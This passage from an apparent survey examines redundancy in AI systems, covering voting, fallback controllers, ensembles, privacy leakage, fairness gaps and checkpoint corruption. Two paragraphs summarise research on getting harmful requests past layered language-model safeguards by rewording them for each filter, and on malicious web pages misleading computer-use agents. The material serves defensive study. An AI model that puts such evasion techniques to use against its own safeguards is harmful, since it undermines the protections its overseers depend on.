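The results for three models appear to be too high because a formula mistakenly multiplies one term by the error rate twice. It gives a reliability of 98.9% for three healthy models, while the standard formula, which Wen and colleagues quote earlier in the paper, gives 94.7%. The mistake also makes three damaged models look more reliable (92.7%) than two healthy models and one damaged one (88.2%). Correcting it lowers the three-model results to about 86% without scheduled restarts and 92% with them, hardly better than a single model. The two-model results don't use this formula, so the advantage of withholding an answer remains.

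The paper also tests the design in the CARLA driving simulator, using three object detectors from the YOLOv5 family. Without scheduled restarts, the car collided in 33 of 40 runs. With a restart every three seconds, it never collided. On one route, longer intervals led to more collisions:

| Time between restarts | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 of 5 |
| 5 seconds | 1 of 5 |
| 7 seconds | 2 of 5 |
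| 9 seconds | 3 of 5 |

These tests show that frequent restarts can help when damage accumulates quickly. A model became compromised after eight seconds on average, far sooner than in the traffic sign analysis, and every restart fully repaired it. The simulation also gave compromised models a two-thirds chance of being prioritized for a restart, although a real system wouldn't be able to identify them. A system that could identify them could restart them immediately. When the voter gave no output, the car kept its previous speed and steering, which is safe only for a short time.

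### Handing control to a simpler controller

Restarting the perception or control models is not enough if they may all make the same mistake. The Simplex arrangement combines a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers have verified for a limited task, such as bringing a car to a stop. A monitor checks whether the capable controller's next action would leave the simple one enough room to keep the car safe. If not, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

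The system must therefore switch to the simple controller before the car reaches a state from which that controller can't recover. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take up to 0.3 seconds to respond, the car can travel another 4 metres, so the system must switch at least 18 metres before an obstacle. If it switches at 15 metres, the simple controller can't prevent a collision. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, the minimum distance is about 32 metres.

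The monitor doesn't have to identify why the capable controller made a mistake, so the arrangement can protect against bugs, learned faults and unfamiliar inputs. But the monitor needs correct information about the car and its surroundings. If it relies on the same faulty pedestrian detector as the controller, it won't detect the need to switch. Perception Simplex addresses this problem with a separate obstacle detector that uses lidar.

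The switching limit should include a margin for measurement errors. A wider margin makes a late switch less likely but causes more unnecessary braking. The system also needs a rule for returning control, such as waiting until the car has been well within the safe range for several seconds. Otherwise it could alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

### An accelerator with two modes

Reconfiguration can also protect some tasks more than others. A satellite might need reliable calculations to avoid a collision but tolerate occasional errors when it searches photographs for clouds. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI accelerator that can switch between a fast mode and a redundant mode.

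The accelerator has 16 processing elements in two groups of eight. In fast mode, the groups work on different parts of an image. In redundant mode, they perform the same calculation one clock cycle apart, so that a brief disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way. The accelerator compares their results before writing them to memory. If the results differ, it restarts that part of the calculation.

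| | Fast mode | Redundant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of speed | 5% | 48% |
| Loss of energy efficiency | 11% | 53% |

These losses are relative to the original accelerator without fault protection and apply to one common type of network layer. The new accelerator also takes up 15% more chip area. In both modes, it protects its connection to memory with error-correcting codes and uses three copies of the small circuit that controls the calculation.

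Tedeschi and colleagues simulated 100,000 faults in the circuits for each of two layer types. In redundant mode, the share of faults that led to a wrong result or a hang fell from about 7% to between 0.20% and 0.25%. Most of the remaining failures came from faults in the voters and error-correction circuits. The accelerator corrected every error it detected, but the tests covered only transient faults. A permanent fault in one group could make the groups' results differ on every attempt.

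Recovery is much faster when the system repeats only the current part of a job instead of the whole job. In one test, a single correction added 5.9% to the running time of a small job and 0.5% to that of a larger one. The accelerator can change modes only while it is idle, so the software has to choose the redundant mode before a critical job starts. The software can't wait for the first error, because the two groups do not check each other in fast mode.

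Another design needs less extra hardware because it uses a general-purpose processor already on the same chip. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (Malik, Suvizi and colleagues, 2026) runs a fast software model of the accelerator on this processor and compares selected results with the accelerator's. If they differ, a slower model simulates the accelerator's circuits in detail, starting from the last correct state. The system then loads the corrected state into the accelerator and continues.

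Checking calculations in software avoids the need for a second accelerator, which roughly doubled the circuitry and power in tests. The software is too slow to check everything, so it concentrates on the calculations that most influence the network's answer. With 30% of the neurons covered, it detected at least 95% of faults in the tests. Other calculations could become more important with a different network or different inputs. The method does not cover permanent faults.

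### Switching between language models

If a request to its usual language model returns an error or takes too long, an application can send the request to another model on different servers, preferably from a different provider. Two models from the same provider may depend on the same network or login service, so one outage could affect both.

When a model fails, the system can switch to another one. An outage is easy to detect, but the system needs a separate check to detect a wrong answer. The new model needs the conversation so far, and it may interpret the same instructions differently.

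Repeating a request can duplicate actions if the model is acting as an agent. For example, if the model sends an email and the connection fails before the application receives confirmation, a second model that restarts the task may send it again. The application therefore needs a record of completed actions, kept outside the model, and a way to check whether an unconfirmed action took place.

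## Which trustworthiness properties does redundancy improve, and which does it harm?

Most redundancy methods aim for correct answers and uninterrupted service. People also expect an AI system to protect their data, treat groups fairly and explain its decisions, and an extra model that helps with one of these aims may hinder another. In 2024, Kharchenko and Odarushchenko assessed which kinds of redundancy could improve each of the properties that make an AI system trustworthy.

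| Property | Can redundancy improve it? | Kinds of redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Version, temporal, structural |
| Robustness | Yes | Version |
| Resilience | Yes | Version, structural, dynamic reconfiguration |
| Safety | Yes | Version, structural |
| Security | In part | Version, for integrity and availability |
| Responsibility | Yes | Version, structural, dynamic reconfiguration |
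| Explainability | Not in general | – |
| Ethics | Not in general | Version, in special cases |
| Lawfulness | Not in general | Version, in special cases |

These entries are the two researchers' judgement, not measurements. Their paper includes a numerical example in which a second version cuts the risk of an unsafe or uncertain output by a factor of five, but they assumed the figures. One version mishandles 10% of inputs, and both versions mishandle the same 2%. Independent versions would both mishandle 1%, so the assumed figures imply a correlation of only 0.11. With the correlation of 0.53 that Bugaud measured across model families on one set of image questions, both versions would mishandle 5.8%, and the risk would fall only by a factor of 1.7. The formula also counts the system as correct whenever either version is right, even though the built-in tests in the example check only hardware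 and software and so can't identify which model is mistaken.

### Accuracy, safety and resilience

The accuracy entries for structural and temporal redundancy apply mainly to hardware faults. Only version redundancy and voting among a language model's varying answers can also correct mistakes a model learned in training.

Kharchenko and Odarushchenko name the risk of common-cause failures as the main criterion for safety. The strongest evidence comes from injecting faults into hardware, as in tests of the Safe-NEureka accelerator. For perception models, much of the evidence comes from driving simulators. Redundancy improves safety only if the system has a safe action to take when its versions disagree.

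Moskalenko and colleagues divide resilience into four stages: preparing for a disturbance, absorbing it, recovering from it, and adapting to cope better with the next one. Their design rules for resilient systems include diversity, spare hardware and the ability to restructure. Voting helps a system absorb a fault, and spares help it recover. Adapting requires new data or a new design, which extra copies do not provide. Moskalenko and colleagues also criticise studies that call a system resilient after measuring how well it absorbs a disturbance but not how fast it recovers. By this standard, the best evidence of resilience comes from training clusters, because experiments on systems such as PHOENIX measured how quickly training resumed.

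### Unusual inputs

Robustness covers both unusual inputs and deliberate attacks, but redundancy works differently against each. An attacker can search for an image that misleads every version, whereas natural conditions such as snow spoil images without targeting the system.

*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) offers some evidence on unusual inputs. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues trained networks to recognise a person's age group, gender or race using FairFace, a collection of face photographs. They combined ten networks at a time into a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of networks that have the same architecture and training data but start from different random weights. On new FairFace photographs, the ensembles were 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than their average member, depending on the task. On UTKFace, a collection from another source,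 the gain was 0.9 to 2.1 points, so most of the benefit remained. However, the change in inputs was mild because both collections consist of ordinary photographs of faces, so the result is little evidence of how ensembles handle something as unfamiliar as a first snowstorm.

### Why an attack carries over to other models

An attacker often doesn't need access to the model under attack, because an adversarial image made for one model frequently misleads others too. Researchers call this transfer.

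To see why, suppose a simplified detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically shifts the total by about 0.05, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the total in the same direction, which shifts it by 5. Now suppose a second detector's weights have the same sign as the first's for 70% of the pixels. The attacker's image shifts the second detector's total by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2, which is still 40 times the typical effect of random changes.

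Real networks are more complicated, but models trained for the same task learn many of the same patterns. Moskalenko and colleagues attribute transfer partly to non-robust features, patterns that help a model recognise an object but that a tiny change to the image can alter. Such features are common in images because an image has so many pixels.

Attackers can also use several models. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes attacks on the averaged output of two substitute models. These attacks also misled other models, including some trained to be resistant.

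### Do several weak defences make a strong one?

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three defences that each combined several weaker ones. One of the three, feature squeezing, ran the same classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the outputs differed too much, it treated the image as an attack. Its designers had reported that it distinguished attacks from ordinary images with 99.74% accuracy, but those attacks were not designed to evade it.

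He and colleagues designed attacks with full knowledge of each defence and defeated all three. They measured how much an attacker had to change an image by the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values. For small colour photographs, the average distance was 0.21 without a defence, 0.95 when the system reduced the colours and 0.21 when it smoothed the image. Even the largest of these changes was imperceptible. The two defences together were not much stronger than colour reduction alone. He and colleagues suggest that combining defences may help so little because attacks transfer between them.

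*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three defences are too few. It proposes training many classifiers, each on a differently transformed version of the images, so that an attack that defeats some may fail against others. This is plausible for attacks that don't take the whole group into account, but these are easier to resist than the ones He and colleagues used.

Recent results are mixed. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) evaluates models that detect intrusions in network traffic. Attacks succeeded 56% of the time against ordinary models, 25% against models trained with adversarial examples, and 3% against an ensemble trained the same way. Combining models may have contributed little to this improvement. On the paper's robustness score, ordinary ensembles averaged 0.74, only slightly above the 0.68 for ordinary models, while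 adversarial training raised the average to 0.80. The successful ensemble was also based on LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, so the trees aren't separate versions whose outputs could be checked against one another.

Safeguards for language models show a similar problem. A developer may add filters on the user's request, a second model that judges requests and answers, and detectors that monitor the first model's internal activity. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven such safeguards to see whether the same harmful requests got past different ones. Without any safeguard, the results of two runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62, partly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly different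 from this, though the estimates were imprecise and may have missed real differences. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty alone can make separate defences fail together.

Of the seven safeguards, the judging model provided most of the protection. It reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, although a different attack method got past it 19% of the time. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. In one test, the complete set refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% expected from the safeguards' separate results. Any safeguard can block a request, so their false alarms add up, as in any one-of-two arrangement.

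Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that an attacker can reword a request for each safeguard. Two safeguards may each let through a different wording of the same harmful request, and each might have stopped the wording that got past the other. Testers therefore have to attack the whole set to learn how well it works, because separate tests can't show this.

### Redundant checks in computer-use agents

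A computer-use agent carries out tasks by looking at the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard, so a malicious web page may mislead it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) divided the work between two models. One writes a complete plan with alternatives for different situations but never sees the screen. The other reads the screen, and its reports determine which alternative the agent follows. A malicious page can't add steps to the plan, but it may still cause the agent to choose the wrong alternative.

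The researchers tested two redundant checks, and attacks defeated both. The first check compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure, but someone who controls part of a page can influence both, so they have a common cause of failure. The second asked an independent model to confirm the first model's report, but that model accepted manipulated reports that looked plausible. Narrow checks missed many kinds of attack, while broader ones raised too many false alarms on harmless pages.

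Splitting the agent into two models used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and adding the independent model raised this to 6.57 times. The strongest protection came from isolating the planning model from the screen, which is not a form of redundancy.

### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Kharchenko and Odarushchenko expect diversity to improve two of the three parts of security, integrity (nobody can tamper with the data or results) and availability (the service keeps running). They expect it to endanger the third, confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), because a system protects confidential data only as well as its weakest version does.

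Running different versions on redundant servers can make tampering much harder but users' data easier to steal. Suppose three servers each run one version and receive every user's data, and an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any one of them. If the servers are identical, a single flaw may open all three, and the attacker has a 1% chance of controlling them all. If they differ so much that the break-ins are independent, the attacker has only about a 0.03% chance of controlling two, which is enough to decide a majority vote. But reading the data takes only one break-in, and the chance of at least one rises from 1% with identical servers to about 3%.

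Availability depends on the voting rule. With a two-of-three vote, an attacker has to disable two servers to stop the service. If the system answers only when all three agree, disabling one is enough.

### What an ensemble reveals about its training data

Data can also leak through a model's answers. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, a successful attack could reveal that someone has the disease. The attack usually relies on the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for training examples.

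*Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu, 2021) found that whenever deep ensembles improved accuracy, they also made membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether an example was in the training data, more effective. This was mainly because the networks agreed more often on training examples than on new ones. Suppose that each of ten networks gives the right label a probability of 0.95 when it recognises an image and 0.30 when it doesn't. If all ten recognise a training image, the average is 0.95. If only seven recognise a new image, the average is about 0.76. A single network would give 0.95 for most images of both kinds, so its confidence reveals less about whether an image was in the training data.

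The table shows the share of training images that one attack identified in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. (The paper prints this rate as 0.1 without a unit, but at 10% the attack would be worse than guessing.)

| Number of networks | Output is the average confidence | Output is the highest confidence among agreeing networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78% | 0.78% |
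| 2 | 2.42% | 0.32% |
| 5 | 4.88% | 0.22% |
| 10 | 6.56% | 0.19% |

The last column shows the remedy that Rezaei and colleagues propose. The ensemble still chooses its label by averaging, so its accuracy doesn't change, but it reports the confidence of the most confident network that chose the same label. This hides how many networks agreed. The reported confidence may be a less useful estimate of how likely the label is to be right. The remedy also fails if the attacker has all the networks and can average their outputs directly.

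On three of the nine data sets, however, the networks hardly ever disagreed, and combining them had little effect on accuracy or privacy. Ensembles also often weakened another kind of attack, which makes small changes to an input and counts how often the label changes. This attack was less effective because an ensemble's labels are more stable.

By the same reasoning, N-version systems may be at risk if they publish their votes. A count such as "ten of ten versions agreed" directly reveals the level of agreement, so a system trained on sensitive data may do better to publish only the result.

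### Unequal benefits for different groups

A vote can improve accuracy overall and still help some groups of people more than others. Schweighofer and colleagues compared deep ensembles with their average member on 15 combinations of a task and a way of dividing people into two groups. Their measures of fairness included statistical parity, which compares how often each group receives the positive result, and equal opportunity, which compares how often the model gives that result to the people in each group who should receive it. The table shows some of the changes in percentage points. A positive number in the last two columns means that the gap between the groups grew.

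| Task | Groups compared | Accuracy | Gap in positive results | Gap in correct positive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, FairFace | Gender | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Age group, FairFace | Race | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Age group, UTKFace | Gender | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Race, UTKFace | Age | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Gender, FairFace | Age | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

Ensembling raised accuracy in every case, but it widened the gaps between groups in some cases and narrowed them in others. The largest changes reduced fairness, mostly where the single networks already had large gaps. When the networks predicted age in FairFace, the ensemble produced more true positives for men but not for women. On medical images, ensembling improved performance only slightly, and fairness also changed less.

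Diversity again explains this. An ensemble can correct a mistake only if its members disagree, and they disagreed more about some groups than others. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this explanation with pictures of T-shirts and shirts. They created two artificial groups. Each input for the first group contained the same picture twice, and each input for the second contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment. The networks could learn different things from the second group's inputs, and only that group benefited from the ensemble.

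Their remedy is to set a separate decision threshold for each group. For example, the system might require a probability of 0.50 for a positive result in one group and 0.45 in the other. In the FairFace age task, this reduced the gap between men and women to that of the single networks and kept the ensemble's extra accuracy. Weighting some networks more than others did not work reliably. Separate thresholds require the system to know each person's group, and meeting one measure of fairness doesn't guarantee meeting the others.

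Schweighofer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ko and colleagues that found only positive effects. The two findings are compatible because Ko and colleagues looked at each group's accuracy. If one group's accuracy rises from 80% to 84% and another's from 80% to 81%, both groups gain, but a three-point gap opens between them. Other work suggests that ensembles make decisions less arbitrary, since a person's result depends less on the random starting weights of one network.

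### Explaining a vote

Kharchenko and Odarushchenko warn that redundancy can make a system harder to explain. For example, a bank might use three models to assess a loan application. Each approves the loan only if it rates both the income and the credit record as good enough.

| | Income good enough | Credit record good enough | Approve the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | No | No |
| Model B | No | Yes | No |
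| Model C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that two of three models rejected the application. It can't say that a majority rated the income too low or the record too poor, because two models rated the income high enough and two rated the record good enough. Voting theorists call this the discursive dilemma. The reasons for a neural network's decision are rarely this clear, so with neural networks the bank would also have to rely on estimates of what influenced each model.

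The bank can still tell the applicant what would change the result. A better credit record would change model A's vote, and a higher income would change model B's, so either would lead to approval. The bank can also report that the vote was close, which it couldn't do with a single model.

Redundancy may even improve explainability if one of the versions is simple. When a car brakes because a rule-based lidar check found an obstacle, engineers can explain the braking without explaining the neural network. This is an exception to the table's "not in general", especially as Kharchenko and Odarushchenko count verifiability as part of explainability.

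Poor explainability can in turn weaken security. Moskalenko and colleagues note that engineers can't find an attack by reading a neural network's weights and have to wait until the network behaves wrongly. In a system where several networks vote on the output, the vote may hide one network's wrong behavior.

### Ethics, lawfulness and responsibility

Researchers disagree about how much redundancy helps a system act ethically. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko think version redundancy can help only if the versions react differently when some of the options are ethically unacceptable, and they apply the same condition to lawfulness. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) recommend using several models, or even several identical components, to prevent unethical decisions.

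Copies of a model repeat any prejudice it has learned, and a majority of different models can share the same prejudice. Lu and colleagues more convincingly propose sending disagreements to a person, but this helps only when the models disagree. Neither paper measures the effect.

The "yes" for responsibility depends on the definition. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko call a system responsible if it respects its user's expectations, ethical norms and the law, and informs the user of possible violations. Redundancy can help with informing the user, since a disagreement between versions can trigger a warning. But responsibility usually also means that someone has to answer for the result, and redundancy can make it harder to determine who.

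If three models recommend speeds of 30, 40 and 80 km/h and the car takes the average, it drives at 50 km/h, which none of them recommended. Each supplier can truthfully say that its model did not choose that speed. With the median, the car would have driven at 40 km/h, so the result depends on the rule for combining the outputs. Whoever chose that rule is an obvious person to hold accountable for the speed, even if the 80 came from a faulty model.

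To trace such a result, investigators need to know which models were running. Lu and colleagues recommend keeping one register of every component, with its version and supplier, and another linking each model to the data and settings used to train it. Both take work to maintain because models change often. For a voting system, the operator would also have to record each version's output and the rule in use at the time, since a restart or a switch to a spare may have changed both.

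### The properties compared

Splitting robustness and security into their parts and adding fairness gives a less uniform picture than the 2024 table.

| Property | Effect of redundancy | Strength of evidence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Often improves | Many experiments, but few fair comparisons with one better model | The versions are similarly good and make different mistakes |
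| Robustness to unusual inputs | Can improve | Moderate for mild changes, weak for large ones | The versions or sensors have different weaknesses |
| Robustness to attacks | Small or uncertain | Several experiments with mixed results | The defence holds against attackers who know the whole system |
| Resilience | Improves absorption and recovery | Strong for training clusters, weaker for learned faults | The system detects the fault and has a sound replacement |
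| Safety | Can improve | Fault injection and simulation | A safe fallback exists and false alarms are tolerable |
| Integrity | Can improve | Mostly reasoning | One flaw does not open a majority of versions |
| Availability | Can improve | Strong for machine failures, mostly reasoning for attacks | The voting rule tolerates a missing version |
| Confidentiality | Often suffers | Experiments on membership inference; reasoning for break-ins | The harm depends on what each version receives and what the output reveals |
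| Fairness | Improves or suffers | One large study of image models, with some contrary findings | Designers measure the gaps between groups and correct them |
| Explainability | Usually suffers | Reasoning only | A simple, rule-based version can be an exception |
| Ethics and lawfulness | No general benefit | Reasoning only | The versions differ on the cases that matter |
| Responsibility | Warnings improve, but blame is harder to assign | Reasoning only | The operator records versions, outputs and voting rules |

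## Where do the methods conflict when they are combined?

A practical system usually needs several kinds of redundancy, because no single kind covers every class of fault. But one method may remove something another relies on. For example, voting depends on comparing outputs, which version redundancy makes harder. Some of these conflicts have appeared in experiments and real incidents. Others are inferred from calculations or from how the methods work, and it is less clear how often they matter.

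### Correct versions that disagree

A voter treats disagreement as a sign of error. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) shows that versions can disagree even when none of them has failed. The problem arises when a program compares a calculated number with a limit and acts on the result. Different versions round differently, so correct versions can produce numbers on opposite sides of the limit. The paper also shows that nothing can guarantee consistent results in such programs.

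In a hypothetical example, three versions of a car's speed controller follow the same rules. They brake hard if the gap to the car ahead is under 20 metres. Otherwise, they brake gently if the gap is closing at more than 5 metres per second, and hold their speed if it isn't. The true gap is almost exactly 20 metres, and it is closing at almost exactly 5 metres per second.

| Version | Calculated gap | Calculated closing speed | Command |
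|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.999 m | 5.001 m/s | Brake hard |
| B | 20.001 m | 5.001 m/s | Brake gently |
| C | 20.001 m | 4.999 m/s | Keep speed |

No two commands match, so there is no majority. A tolerance in the voter doesn't help, because the calculated numbers are close but the commands are not. Rounding the gap to whole metres before the comparison only moves the problem to 19.5 metres, since 19.499 becomes 19 and 19.501 becomes 20.

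Rounding differences between ordinary programs are tiny, so a decision threshold rarely falls between their results. Trained models differ by much more. If two detectors' confidence scores differ by 0.05 and are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reporting threshold of 0.5 falls between them for about one image in 20. If the scores differed by one millionth, this would happen for about one image in a million. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they suggest that the problem is far more common among trained models.

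The versions could exchange their calculated values and agree on one, such as the median, before comparing it with the limit. They would then choose the same command, but an error in the agreed value would affect all of them. A less intrusive option is for each version to report how close its value came to the limit. The voter can then treat a disagreement close to the limit as a tie and choose the safest command. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, Pullum proposes a voter for programs that can have several correct results, and considers the lack of such methods one of the limits on the practical use of N-version programming.

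### Exact comparison on different hardware

Exact comparison works only if fault-free hardware repeats its results bit for bit. On one Nvidia Tesla T4 graphics processor, Khosla repeated 44 test computations, including matrix products in three number formats and a complete block of a language model, and got identical bits every time. He warns that this holds only for that combination of processor, driver and software. Two versions of his checksum routine disagreed because one added in 32-bit arithmetic and the other in 64-bit.

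A designer might run the second copy on a different type of chip to protect against a design fault in the first chip. The two chips may then add numbers in different orders and get slightly different results, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and errors within that tolerance can pass unnoticed.

In a language model, a tiny numerical difference can also change the answer. If the two most probable next words have probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.3999, a change in the fourth decimal place can reverse their order. At temperature 0, the model then chooses a different word, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. Two fault-free machines can therefore produce different texts from the same prompt.

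Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar disagreement within a single system. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. On the TPUs, Claude computed the probabilities of the next word in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates code for the chip, converted some operations to 32-bit arithmetic to save time. Operations that should have identified the same word as most probable sometimes identified different words, and the most probable word was dropped from the selection. Anthropic later moved more of these operations to 32-bit arithmetic, which made them slightly less efficient.

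The three types of hardware served different requests and did not check one another, but the incident still shows how hard it is to interpret differences between platforms. According to Anthropic, three overlapping bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the problem looked like random variation.

One solution is to compare outputs bit for bit within each type of hardware and allow a tolerance between types. For language models, comparing the probabilities of the next word after the same text also works better than comparing finished answers. In the example above, the probabilities differ by only 0.0002, which is easy to recognise as rounding because a serious fault would make them differ by much more. Another of Anthropic's bugs occasionally gave a high probability to Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, and such a comparison would probably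 have revealed it.

### A second version and the part that switches to it

A second version is useful only if the system can switch to it at the right time. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko model a system with two channels, each able to do the whole task, and a separate part that checks the channels and switches between them. In simplified form, the probability that the system works correctly is

P = H(1 − B)R,

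where H covers hardware and software failures in the channels, B is the share of inputs that the system mishandles, and R is the reliability of the checking and switching part. In the example already described, a second version lowers B from 0.1 to 0.02, which gives the fivefold reduction in risk if H and R are close to 1.

Kharchenko and Odarushchenko state that R is lower with two versions than with one. This is plausible because the checking part has to handle outputs that differ even when nothing has failed. But they calculate the fivefold gain by assuming that R is about the same in both cases. The table shows the results without that assumption, with H set to 1. The one-version system is assigned an R of 0.999, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.101.

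| R with two versions | Probability of failure | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.021 | 4.8 times |
| 0.99 | 0.030 | 3.4 times |
| 0.95 | 0.069 | 1.5 times |
| 0.917 | 0.101 | None |
| 0.90 | 0.118 | Risk rises by 17% |

Below about 0.917, the second version does more harm than good. The values of R are illustrative, but the calculation shows that a designer must weigh switch failures against the benefit of diversity.

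The model also relies on the system choosing the right version. If each of the two versions mishandles 10% of inputs, including the shared 2%, exactly one of them is wrong on 16%. If the system picks at random in these cases, it is wrong in half of them, and its total error rate is 2% + 8% = 10%, the same as for a single version. To halve that rate, it would have to pick the right version in about 81% of these cases.

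The system can avoid this choice by withholding its answer whenever the versions disagree. It then gives a wrong answer on at most 2% of inputs but no answer on at least 16%. The system can instead give one version priority, as the Simplex arrangement does.

### Handing over to a different model

An identical spare can take over in the middle of a task by loading the failed component's state, which is how PHOENIX replaces training machines. A differently built spare usually can't use that state. For example, a language model can't use results cached by a model with different weights, so it has to process the conversation from the beginning. If the conversation has 100,000 tokens and the model processes 10,000 per second, the user waits 10 seconds.

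In a car, the delay could matter more. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van just before the detector fails. The old detector had been tracking the pedestrian, but its replacement has no record of anyone there and detects only the van.

The models could share information in a form that both can use, such as the text of the conversation or a list of objects with their positions and speeds. But the spare would then also receive any errors from the old detector, such as a pedestrian who was never there, and any malicious instructions in the conversation. Alternatively, the spare can process all the inputs from the start and build up its own state, which takes as much computation as running a second model.

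These drawbacks follow from how the models work, and the examples are hypothetical. Anthropic's incident offers some indirect evidence about a related problem, that of keeping a conversation on one server. A routing bug sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. A routine change in how the system distributed requests then raised this share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server, so some users had repeated problems. In such a system, a retry is likely to reach the same faulty server.

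### Faults that masking hides

A majority vote can hide the need to replace a component. If three channels answer a yes-or-no question and each fails independently with probability 0.001, their majority fails with a probability of about 0.000003. If one channel breaks and always gives the wrong answer, the other two outvote it, and users notice nothing. But the vote now fails whenever either of the remaining two fails, which has a probability of about 0.002, twice the failure rate of a single working channel.

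A software workaround can have the same effect. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable word at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding, in which a routine that quickly finds the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain settings.

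Anthropic says that its tests missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed problems. This is only one incident, and Anthropic was not using a voter, but a voter can hide a fault much as Claude's recoveries did.

Recording every disagreement, even those the voter can resolve, can reveal faults that voting would otherwise hide. A single mismatch between identical copies reveals a fault, but some disagreement between different models is normal. If three detectors are each right on 90% of images and fail independently, each one is in the minority on 9% of images. If one detector's accuracy falls to 80%, it is in the minority on 17%. One disagreement is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but over 1,000 separate images that detector's count of minority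 votes would rise from about 90 to 170, far more than chance would explain.

*Scheme for Comparing Results of Diverse Software Versions* proposes a method that chooses a result and also identifies faulty versions and faulty comparators. It needs fewer comparisons than a majority vote and can usually deliver a correct result even when most versions are faulty. This can work if the faulty versions give different wrong results. For example, if five versions return 7, 7, 9, 12 and 15, the two matching results are probably right. Language models are less likely to meet this condition because they often choose the same wrong answer.

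### Corruption saved in a checkpoint

If a silent error damages the weights and the system saves a checkpoint before detecting the error, rolling back to that checkpoint restores the damaged weights. Faults in the queries and keys of attention hardly change the loss at first, so a system could easily save several checkpoints before anyone noticed the damage. This is an inference, because Xia and colleagues did not test rollback to a damaged checkpoint.

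A checksum over the saved file can't reveal the problem, because it shows only that the file has not changed since the system saved it. Comparing the workers' copies of the model may not help either, because once the workers have averaged a corrupted gradient and applied it, all their copies contain the same error.

If a system keeps a fixed number of checkpoints, saving more often can leave it with none from before an error. If an error takes an hour to discover, a system that saves every 9.5 minutes must keep eight checkpoints to be sure that at least one is older than the error, while a system that saves every 73 seconds must keep 51. Keeping the two latest checkpoints and one from each of the last few hours takes less storage.

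Rolling back to a sound checkpoint may lose more progress than the fault itself. In experiments by Altenbernd and Wiesner, each injected fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average, so returning to a checkpoint from 500 steps earlier would lose more progress than such a fault. Rollback may still be better for faults with lasting effects.

A restart can also make error detection less reliable. TrainSDC compares the growth of signals in each step with values from 64 recent steps, but it does not save this history in its checkpoints. After a restart, it begins with values recorded when the detector was first set up. If normal values have changed since then, it may miss faults or raise false alarms until it has collected enough new values. Xia and colleagues did not measure this effect, because none of their main training runs was interrupted. Saving the history with each checkpoint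 would avoid the problem.

### Strict checks and lost service

A stricter check may detect more faults, but it also interrupts the system more often when nothing is wrong.

Xia and colleagues measured the trade-off for the part of TrainSDC that compares signals across GPUs. They varied the alarm limit, which is how far one GPU can deviate before the system raises an alarm and repeats the computation. The limit is a multiple of the largest normal deviation. "Small" faults corrupted 10 numbers and "large" faults corrupted 100,000.

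| Model | Alarm limit | False alarms | Small faults detected | Large faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.0 | 16.5% of steps | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.5 | 1.5% | 35% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2.5 | 0% | 35% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 | 8.5% | 15% | 67% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5 | 0% | 15% | 67% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.5 | 0% | 15% | 67% |

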